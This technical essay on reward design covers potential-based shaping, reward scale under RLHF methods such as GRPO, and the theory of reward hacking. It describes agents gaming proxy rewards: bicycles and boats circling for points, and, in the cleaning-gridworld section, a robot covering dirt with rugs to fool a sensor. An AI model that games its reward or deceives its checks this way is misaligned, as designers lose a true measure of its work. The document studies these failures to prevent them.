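If Δ is zero for every pair of states, then setting Φ(*s*) = −*F*(*s*, end) turns this equation into *F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), so the addition is potential-based. If Δ is positive for some pair, an original reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the longer one makes the direct route better, but adding the extras puts the longer one ahead by Δ/2. If Δ is negative for some pair, the same original reward makes the longer route better, but adding the extras puts the direct one ahead.

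The bonus for moving from A to B has a Δ of 1. If the agent could also go directly from A to G for a reward of 0.5, but got no reward at G when it arrived through B, the bonus would make the detour worth 1, more than the direct route. So a bad bonus can do harm even where the agent can't loop.

The converse means that any other addition changes the best behaviour in at least one environment, but the same addition can be harmless in others. In the looping example, a bonus of 0.8 makes the loop worth 4.21 and finishing worth 4.4, so finishing is still best. The bonus is safe up to about 0.84, but a designer has to know how the environment works to find that limit.

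Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. He writes the search for the best policy as a linear program that solves for how often the agent takes each action in each state. Potential-based additions reduce to a constant in this program, so they don't affect the answer. Any other addition could affect it unless someone tuned that addition to the environment's transition probabilities. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even given certain kinds of knowledge about how states follow one another.

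Multiplying every reward by a positive constant also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the wider set of changes that have this effect.

### Paths that stop

Many tasks end after a finite number of steps, and then the term γ^T Φ(*s*_T) doesn't vanish. It depends on where and when the path ends, which the agent can influence. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 0 + 900 = 900 for entering the first and 100 + 9 = 109 for entering the second, before subtracting the previous state's potential, which is the same for both. The shaped reward favours the wrong end state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

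Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move. He explains that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops does work, because the shaping reward on the final move then cancels whatever the agent gained or lost by moving to states with higher or lower potentials.

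The rule applies whether an episode ends at a goal or at a time limit. A state where time runs out counts as an end state for that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ also shows that breaking the rule can mislead groups of agents. In a two-player game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10, a large enough potential on the worst outcome creates a new equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own action.

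*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task with a time limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99. Since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, the leftover at the time limit is at most 4% of the largest potential. That error is small, but in the same task the zero rule can give a larger immediate reward for stepping into lava than for moving towards the goal. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the farthest point has −1. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so lava has a potential of 0, the same as the goal. An agent at half the maximum distance therefore earns an immediate 0.5 by stepping into lava, but at most 0.12 by stepping towards the goal.

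Over a whole episode, the added rewards have the same total whether the agent ends in lava or at the goal, so the best policy is still to reach the goal. But early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned the reward for reaching the goal, and the 0.5 bonus for entering lava may attract it. Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the end states turns that bonus into a penalty of 0.5. It also subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every ordinary step and makes the added reward for entering the goal negative. The theorem holds for both versions, so the designer can't use it to choose between them.

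### The bicycle, the soccer player and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first version rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

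Here the fault was in the shaping term. Klassen illustrates it with a short track where each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move raises its reward to 2, while a move back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time, and with no limit on repetitions, the total eventually exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 at each stage, moving back also subtracts 3, so the two moves together total −2, as they did without the bonus.

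Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The natural reward is for scoring goals, and the designer adds one for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. This is also a shaping fault, because the added reward comes with no penalty for losing the ball.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, took the same risk but handled it differently. They bred a team of soccer programs for a 1998 simulator competition by repeatedly recombining and altering the more successful ones. Because early teams almost never scored, they also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. They scaled each kind of credit to outweigh all the lesser kinds combined. Getting near the ball earned thousandths of a point, kicking it earned hundredths, a goal earned a whole point, and a win earned 20 points more than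 a tie.

These credits were not potential-based, so they could still affect which of two teams was preferred when neither had scored. But each credit was capped per game, so kicking the ball could never earn as much as a goal. Andre and Teller report that once a team learned to score, these credits had no appreciable effect. Their team finished mid-table, behind 17 others.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat-racing agent that also went round in circles, but for a different reason. It was trained on the video game CoastRunners, where most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed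 into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) present the boat as an example of badly designed shaping, with the targets as the extra reward. By OpenAI's account, however, the game's score was the whole reward, not an addition to a reward for finishing, so the fault was in the main objective. By the shaping theorem, adding a potential-based reward to the game's score would have left the best behaviour unchanged, and circling would still have earned more than finishing.

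### A robot that hides the dirt

An experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) combines a safe form of shaping with a faulty main objective. A simulated robot works on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The true reward is 1 for each unit that reaches the bin. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean, including those where a rug covers the dirt. Laying a rug is an easy change because it takes one action and leaves the dirt in the room.

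Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it stood on, which gave the maximum sensor reading of 24, and delivered nothing. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9 on the sensor, with 3.6 of 4 units delivered. The sensor readings therefore barely distinguished the two policies.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each possible action, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward was the change in the sensor count plus a potential-based term for approaching the next dirt or the bin. The final policy ended with a sensor count of 23, covered two units and delivered none.

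The shaping term doesn't explain this result, because covering dirt would have earned just as much reward without it. Grześ's rule requires setting the potential to zero at step 40, which Osei doesn't mention doing. But with the γ of 0.95 and the small scale used here, the leftover shaping reward is only about 0.03 for each cell of distance, compared with 1 for each unit of dirt hidden from the sensor.

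A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Half of every training batch came from recordings of honest deliveries.

| Final policy | Sensor reading | Units covered | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor alone | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties and recordings | 23 | 0 | 2 |

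Osei proves that in this environment the rise in the sensor count equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still on board. A hard cap of *K* on penalised events would therefore guarantee that the rise exceeds deliveries by at most *K*. Osei didn't train an agent under such a cap, and the proof assumes the robot carries only one unit at a time.

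Two of Osei's published figures conflict with other details Osei gives. For the second agent, Osei reports a rise of 3, from two deliveries and one penalised event. This agent covered nothing, so it must have been carrying a unit when time ran out, yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt. For the first agent, Osei reports a rise of 2 and a final reading of 23. The grid starts with 20 cells that look clean, which would make the rise 3, so either the reported rise or the final reading must be wrong.

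The improvement also can't be credited to the penalty alone. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the recorded deliveries, and the agent's performance fell back towards the first agent's. Both agents trained on a single layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether either behaviour carries over to other layouts. The penalty needed a signal that could detect covering, which the sensor couldn't do. A designer with that signal could have used it to stop counting covered cells as clean.

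### Choosing a potential

A potential that doesn't change the best policy can still make that policy easier or harder to find. Many learning methods keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values have the potential added. Shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent an initial guess about which states are valuable.

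The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but anyone who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set each state's potential to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so it doesn't need an outside estimate.

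*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potential from a model that handles both images and text, and keeps improving the potential as training goes on. Earlier work had shown that a changing potential still leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The added rewards cancel as long as a state's potential isn't updated between the agent's arrival in that state and its departure.

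*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) bases its potential on a language model's feedback and acknowledges that the theorem doesn't limit how much a bad potential can slow learning, for instance by steering the agent away from the states it most needs to explore. The paper's pilot experiment ran without shaping, so it doesn't show whether the paper's own potential speeds learning up or slows it down.

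A common way to encourage exploration is to give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but this can distract it from the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) presents a method for converting such bonuses into potential-based ones, which leave the best behaviour unchanged. In two small test environments, the method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

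*PGPO* (2026) applies the formula to agents that take many turns to complete a task. It estimates how promising each state is from a group of attempts that pass through that state, then uses the change in this estimate from one state to the next to assign credit to actions. The original theorem covers fixed potentials added to a reward, so its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to this use.

Language models can also write reward functions directly, but these need not take the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, since they omit the discount correction and may include terms such as penalties for making no progress. Giving a bonus only once for each milestone stops an agent from collecting it in a loop, but can still change which route is best. Bonuses given at every step are riskier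 in tasks that end, because an agent can collect more of them by delaying the finish.

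## How much of a reward's numerical scale does a training method use?

Adding a potential-based term changes the rewards an agent receives but not which policy is best, so finding the best policy doesn't depend on every detail of the rewards. Picking the best of several answers depends only on the order of their scores, so applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the choice the same. But if training makes each answer more or less likely according to its score, doubling the scores can change the resulting model. In the terms of measurement theory, each method treats the reward as a particular scale type. This classification is an inference, since most of the results come from machine learning researchers who don't use it.

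### Sorting rewards by their effects

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study systems that learn a reward from data, such as demonstrations or comparisons. Several rewards often fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Put two rewards in the same class if they would produce the same data. Then sort the rewards again by the result someone wants from them, such as the best policy. If *f*(*R*) is the data that a reward *R* produces and *g*(*R*) is the wanted result, the data are sufficient when

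*g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂) whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂).

The result must stay the same under every change to the reward that leaves the data the same. This requirement has the same form as the invariance test for meaningful statements.

The relevant changes include potential-based shaping and multiplying every reward by a positive constant. If an action has several possible outcomes and the reward depends on which one occurs, a designer can also raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another so that the action's mean reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes leave each kind of data or result unchanged. In the table, a path is a whole run from a starting state.

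| What someone observes or computes | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential-based shaping; redistribution among an action's outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | None |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
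| Noiseless comparisons of parts of paths | Multiplication by a positive constant; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole paths | At least multiplication by a positive constant and shaping with equal starting potentials |
| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | Multiplication by a positive constant; shaping with equal starting potentials |

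In every row, rewards for moves that can never happen are also free to vary.

A Boltzmann-rational policy favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. If β is 1 and two actions' values differ by 1, it takes the better one 73% of the time. Doubling every reward raises this to 88%. An optimal policy takes the better action every time in both cases, so it doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

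The changes allowed in the first row can reorder all the policies that aren't optimal. Skalse and colleagues note that training often fails to find an optimal policy, so preserving the order of all policies may be prudent.

### What a judge's mistakes reveal

Suppose a judge compares two paths with returns *G*₁ and *G*₂. In the noisy model, the judge prefers the second with probability

exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂)).

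With a β of 1, the judge picks the better path 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. A judge who never makes mistakes picks the better path every time, whether the gap is 1 or 100, so perfect judgements carry less information about the reward than imperfect ones.

This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, on seeing each pair compared many times, and on knowing β. Doubling every return and halving β gives the same preference frequencies, so the unit of return comes from an assumption about the judge.

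Noiseless comparisons can sometimes determine the ratio between rewards too. Suppose an agent can repeat either of two actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and the judge considers one use of the second action exactly as good as two uses of the first in a row. If the first action's reward is 1, the second's must be 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so only the unit remains undetermined. In another environment that Skalse and colleagues describe, the first move has a positive reward and all later moves have none. Comparisons there never involve a sum of two nonzero rewards, so any positive value for the first move's reward fits them.

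### Why order fails under chance

An agent with a complete ranking of paths can follow the best one if each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, the agent has to choose between gambles, and a ranking of paths isn't enough to do that. As with the cubed scores in the earlier example, changing the returns can reverse which gamble has the higher mean, even if the ranking stays the same.

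A person's choices between gambles can provide the missing information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximizing the mean of some utility function. That function is unique except for its unit and zero point, so utility has an interval scale.

We can measure the utility of the middle path by setting the worst path at 0 and the best at 1, then offering a person either the middle path for certain or a gamble between the other two. The middle path's utility is the probability of the best path at which the person is indifferent between these options. It is 0.5 if the returns are 0, 1 and 2, and 0.1 if they are 0, 1 and 10. The values of the two end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the person's preferences determine where the middle path falls between them.

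Skalse and colleagues show which changes to individual rewards alter only the unit or zero point of the returns. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the unit, and shaping with a potential that has the same value at every starting state moves the zero point. Conversely, if two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every path, the rewards differ only by shaping. This is because, from any state the agent can reach, the returns for the rest of the path differ by an amount that depends only on that state, and those amounts form a potential.

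### Three answers scored in four ways

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores answers to a prompt, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the formula for noisy comparisons with β set to 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding a constant to the scores of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted probability of any choice between them. Because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

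Developers can use the scores in several ways. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. KL-regularized training raises the mean score but subtracts a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(*r*/λ).

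Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The table applies all three methods, with *n* = 2 and λ = 1, to a bad, a middling and a good answer that are equally likely under the original model. Each cell lists the answers' values in that order.

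| Scores | Best of 2 | KL-regularized probabilities | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 11%, 33%, 56% | 0.005%, 0.012%, 99.98% | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |

Best-of-2 misses the good answer only when neither draw produces it. The probability of this is 4/9, no matter how high the good answer's score is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the general formula for best-of-n using only the ranking of the answers.

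KL-regularized training uses the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities. Doubling every score does change the trained model, in the same way that halving λ would. A developer who rescales the scores can therefore get the same model by multiplying λ by the same factor.

GRPO ignores a reward's unit and zero point, but it still uses the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. When the best score rises from 2 to 10, the group mean rises too, so GRPO goes from treating the middling answer as neutral to discouraging it. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that when a group has only two answers, the better one's advantage is 1 and the worse one's is −1, whatever the gap between their scores.

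The reward's scale cancels out separately for each prompt. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2, so small differences in quality on one prompt can count as much as large differences on another.

A method that ignores the scale, such as best-of-*n*, can still suffer from mistakes in the order. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-*n* relies heavily on the very top of the ranking. When it picks from 64 answers, nearly half of its picks come from the top 1% of the score distribution. In one test, they gave a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Selection worked best with 4 candidates, and the share of correct answers was about 6 percentage points lower with 256 than with 4. Such declines were rare in their tests on public data from several subjects, appearing only in code generation.

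The spread of the scores can also affect how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses policy gradient, a common family of training methods, with a KL penalty. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model initially produces, the true reward rises slowly, even if the reward model ranks those answers accurately. A more accurate reward model can therefore lead to slower learning than a less accurate one whose scores are further apart.

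### How much an improvement matters

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better style or spelling on the other two, so Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, Model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the best model from such comparisons alone.

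The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better answer. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would assign both improvements about the same size. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't directly measure how often people prefer one answer to the other.

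Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted amounts it hadn't seen with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. That test favours the first model, since it was trained to predict the same kind of number. The amounts were also hypothetical.

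Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the problem remains with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes. In their example, a model can't tell three questions apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them. These values fit the example:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
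| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Earlier work showed that standard training on human comparisons is equivalent to this points system, so the training chooses A although C has the highest total value. If the model could distinguish the questions, it could use A for the first two and B for the third, and the rankings alone would be enough. Because it can't, it has to use one strategy for all three, and choosing that strategy is like choosing a gamble.

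Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some set of values under which the trained model is much worse than the best one available. The ratio of the best model's value to the trained model's value can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies.

### Adding rewards with different units

Developers often want answers that are good in several ways, and they usually add up a separate reward for each. Suppose one translation scores 0.9 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.3. If accuracy is expressed as a percentage instead, the totals are 50.9 and 70.6, and the second wins, although each reward still ranks the two translations as before. The scales determine how much weight each reward has in the sum, and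 the developer may have set those weights without noticing.

Wang and colleagues proposed giving the rewards a common meaning before adding them. For each prompt they choose a reference answer that is good enough, and replace the reward *r* with

*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref).

Here σ converts a Bradley–Terry difference into a probability, so *u* is the log probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements on each property are independent, the sum is the log probability that the answer is good enough on every property.

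For example, suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Each answer's raw Bradley–Terry rewards add up to the same total. After the transformation, the first answer has a 0.81 probability of being good on both and the second about 0.45, so training with λ = 1 favours the first by a factor of about 1.8.

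The transformation also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. With λ = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes that answer about 10 times as likely under raw rewards, but only 1% more likely under transformed rewards.

Subtracting the reference matters because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so applying a curve to the unadjusted reward gives an arbitrary result. When Wang and colleagues applied the curve without subtracting the reference, training worked worse than with raw rewards. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as the formula for KL-regularized training predicts. With both steps, a small PaLM 2 model exceeded the median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often than with a weighted sum of raw rewards.

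When GRPO is trained on a sum of rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale of the total but not the differences in scale between the individual rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the larger spread dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

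Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English instead, and one example of this scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

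The remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results. Changing the unit or zero point of either reward then no longer affects the order of the advantages. With this method, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same step, then normalize again across the whole training batch. They point out that when a group has two answers, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer earns one more reward than the other or two more. Normalizing each reward first makes the advantage twice as large in the second case. They also claim that it separates three answers that each earn exactly one of two rewards, but their example doesn't work. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, the two sets of normalized values are opposites and add up to zero for every answer.

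In tests of calling software tools, normalizing rewards separately raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in some versions of GRPO, left accuracy at 29.3%, but no answers were correctly formatted.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) mentions another problem with normalizing a sum of rewards. When one reward tends to rise as another falls, the totals can be nearly equal. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then turns noise into large advantages.

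*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalizing the sum of the rewards discards information about trade-offs, because two answers with the same total get the same advantage. But a developer who has chosen the weights carefully may want equal totals to be treated equally. Normalizing each reward separately replaces the developer's chosen trade-off with one that depends on how much each reward varies within the group, which can change as the model learns.

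Adjusting the weights on rewards doesn't reliably restore the developer's priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on the share of answers over the limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. When each reward was normalized separately, this change raised accuracy on a hard competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

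### When the environment changes

A learned reward may be equivalent to the true one in training but not elsewhere. Suppose an action leads to a wet road or a dry road with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A learned reward of −99 for the wet road and 101 for the dry one has the same mean, so it gives the same Q-values and the same best policy. If the wet road's probability rises to 0.6, the learned reward's mean falls to −19, while the true mean is still 1.

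Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any true reward and any two environments that differ in how likely each outcome is. For any choice of mean rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ, some reward has the same means as the true one in the first environment and the chosen means in the second. The proof treats each action's two means as two linear equations in the rewards for the outcomes, which always have a solution when the probabilities differ.

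The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but not that training is likely to find it. A small change in the environment also does great damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the probability of a wet road rose only to 0.51, for example, it would take rewards of −999 and 1,001 to produce a mean of −19. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage from small changes.

The result covers rewards learned from Q-values or anything computed from them, including the behaviour of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. It doesn't apply if the reward can depend only on the state and action, because such a reward can't be redistributed among outcomes. But that restriction helps only if the true reward has the same form. Potential-based shaping doesn't cause this problem, since it preserves the best policy whatever the probabilities are.

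Noisy comparisons of parts of paths determine the reward for each outcome that is possible in training, so they avoid the problem for those outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also suggest collecting data from several environments. In the road example, knowing the action's mean reward at wet-road probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would determine both rewards exactly.

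## Can a proxy reward be safe against every change of behaviour?

A learned reward that matches the true one in training can stop matching it when the environment changes. Most proxies don't fully match the true reward even in the environment they were designed for. A designer might still hope that whenever an agent's proxy return goes up, its true return at least doesn't go down.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

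*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the mean returns under the two rewards. An agent that switches from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The definition assumes nothing about the order in which training tries policies, because nobody can reliably predict it.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

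In Skalse and colleagues' main example, a household robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each room has a fixed value, and the robot's return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy total never comes with a lower true total |
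| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic alone over the other two rooms, which are worth 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, over the kitchen, worth 3 |

Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the details a proxy omits must not matter more together than any single detail it includes. If all rooms are equally valuable to clean, a proxy that omits only the kitchen is safe, but one that omits both the kitchen and the bedroom is not.

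Unhackability is a weaker requirement than the survival test for metrics. With true values of 1, 1, 1 and proxy values of 1, 1, 0, a robot that cleans the attic instead of the kitchen raises its proxy return from 0 to 1, while its true return stays at 1. The proxy doesn't survive this change, but the pair is still unhackable because the true return didn't fall. Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, called simplification. A simplified reward may give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ, but it never reverses their order. It also never gives different returns to policies whose true returns are equal, which is the survival test if the substance is the true return.

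The safe cases in the table also depend on the robot choosing its actions deterministically. Suppose it can act at random, and the proxy ignores the kitchen. Always cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, gives a mean return of 0.5 under both rewards, so switching to it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The other safe pair, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and proxy values of 1, 1 and 1, fails in the same way. Cleaning only the kitchen, nine times in ten, gives a mean proxy return of 0.9 and a mean true return of 1.8, while always cleaning only the attic gives 1 under both.

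### The impossibility theorem

Skalse and colleagues consider any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, according to the current state. They prove that if two rewards are unhackable over all these policies, then the rewards are equivalent or at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

The paper's abstract states only that one of the rewards must be constant. The theorem also allows the two rewards to be equivalent, as a reward and its double are. Trivial rewards include constant ones and, when runs never end, a potential-based shaping term on its own.

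The theorem holds because the mean return is linear in how often the agent does each thing. If *N*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted, then

*J* = the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *N*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions.

A reward therefore determines which trade-offs between outcomes raise the return. Suppose a clean kitchen is truly worth 2 and a clean attic 1, but the proxy values both at 1. If the robot becomes 20 percentage points less likely to clean the kitchen and 30 points more likely to clean the attic, its proxy return rises by 0.1 and its true return falls by 0.1. A deterministic policy either cleans a room or doesn't, but a random policy can trade the chance of cleaning one room for the chance of cleaning another in almost any proportion. To prevent every change that raises the proxy return but lowers the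 true return, the proxy must match the true reward's relative values for all the trade-offs the environment allows.

Suppose an agent can choose its policy by tossing a coin once at the start, and then stick to the result. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy, so we can rescale both rewards to give the best policy 1 and the worst 0. Every other policy must then also have the same score on both rewards. If a policy scored 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, the agent could switch to it from a fair coin toss between the best and worst policies, which scores 0.5 on both. That switch would raise the proxy score and lower the true one.

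An agent that chooses afresh at every step can't always copy this coin toss. In a hallway, for example, picking left or right at random at each step differs from picking one direction at random and keeping to it. Skalse and colleagues cover such agents with a geometric proof. It requires only a small region of policies where every action's probability can move up or down, so the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, or only policies that, in each state, take one action at least 99% of the time.

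Because returns are linear, two non-trivial equivalent rewards have returns related by

proxy return = *a* × true return + *b*, with *a* > 0.

A non-trivial proxy is safe against every change of behaviour only if it differs from the true return just in its unit and zero point, as interval scales such as Fahrenheit and Celsius differ from each other. A non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward therefore cannot be safe against every change, so any guarantee for it must be limited to certain changes.

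### Restricting the policies

One restriction is to consider only a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually change the reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at the first such tie the changed reward is no longer equivalent to the original but hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

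*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest counterexample has two policies, A and B. If the true reward ranks A above B, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverse the ranking, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair. The paper calls the omission minor because the extra condition is easy to meet.

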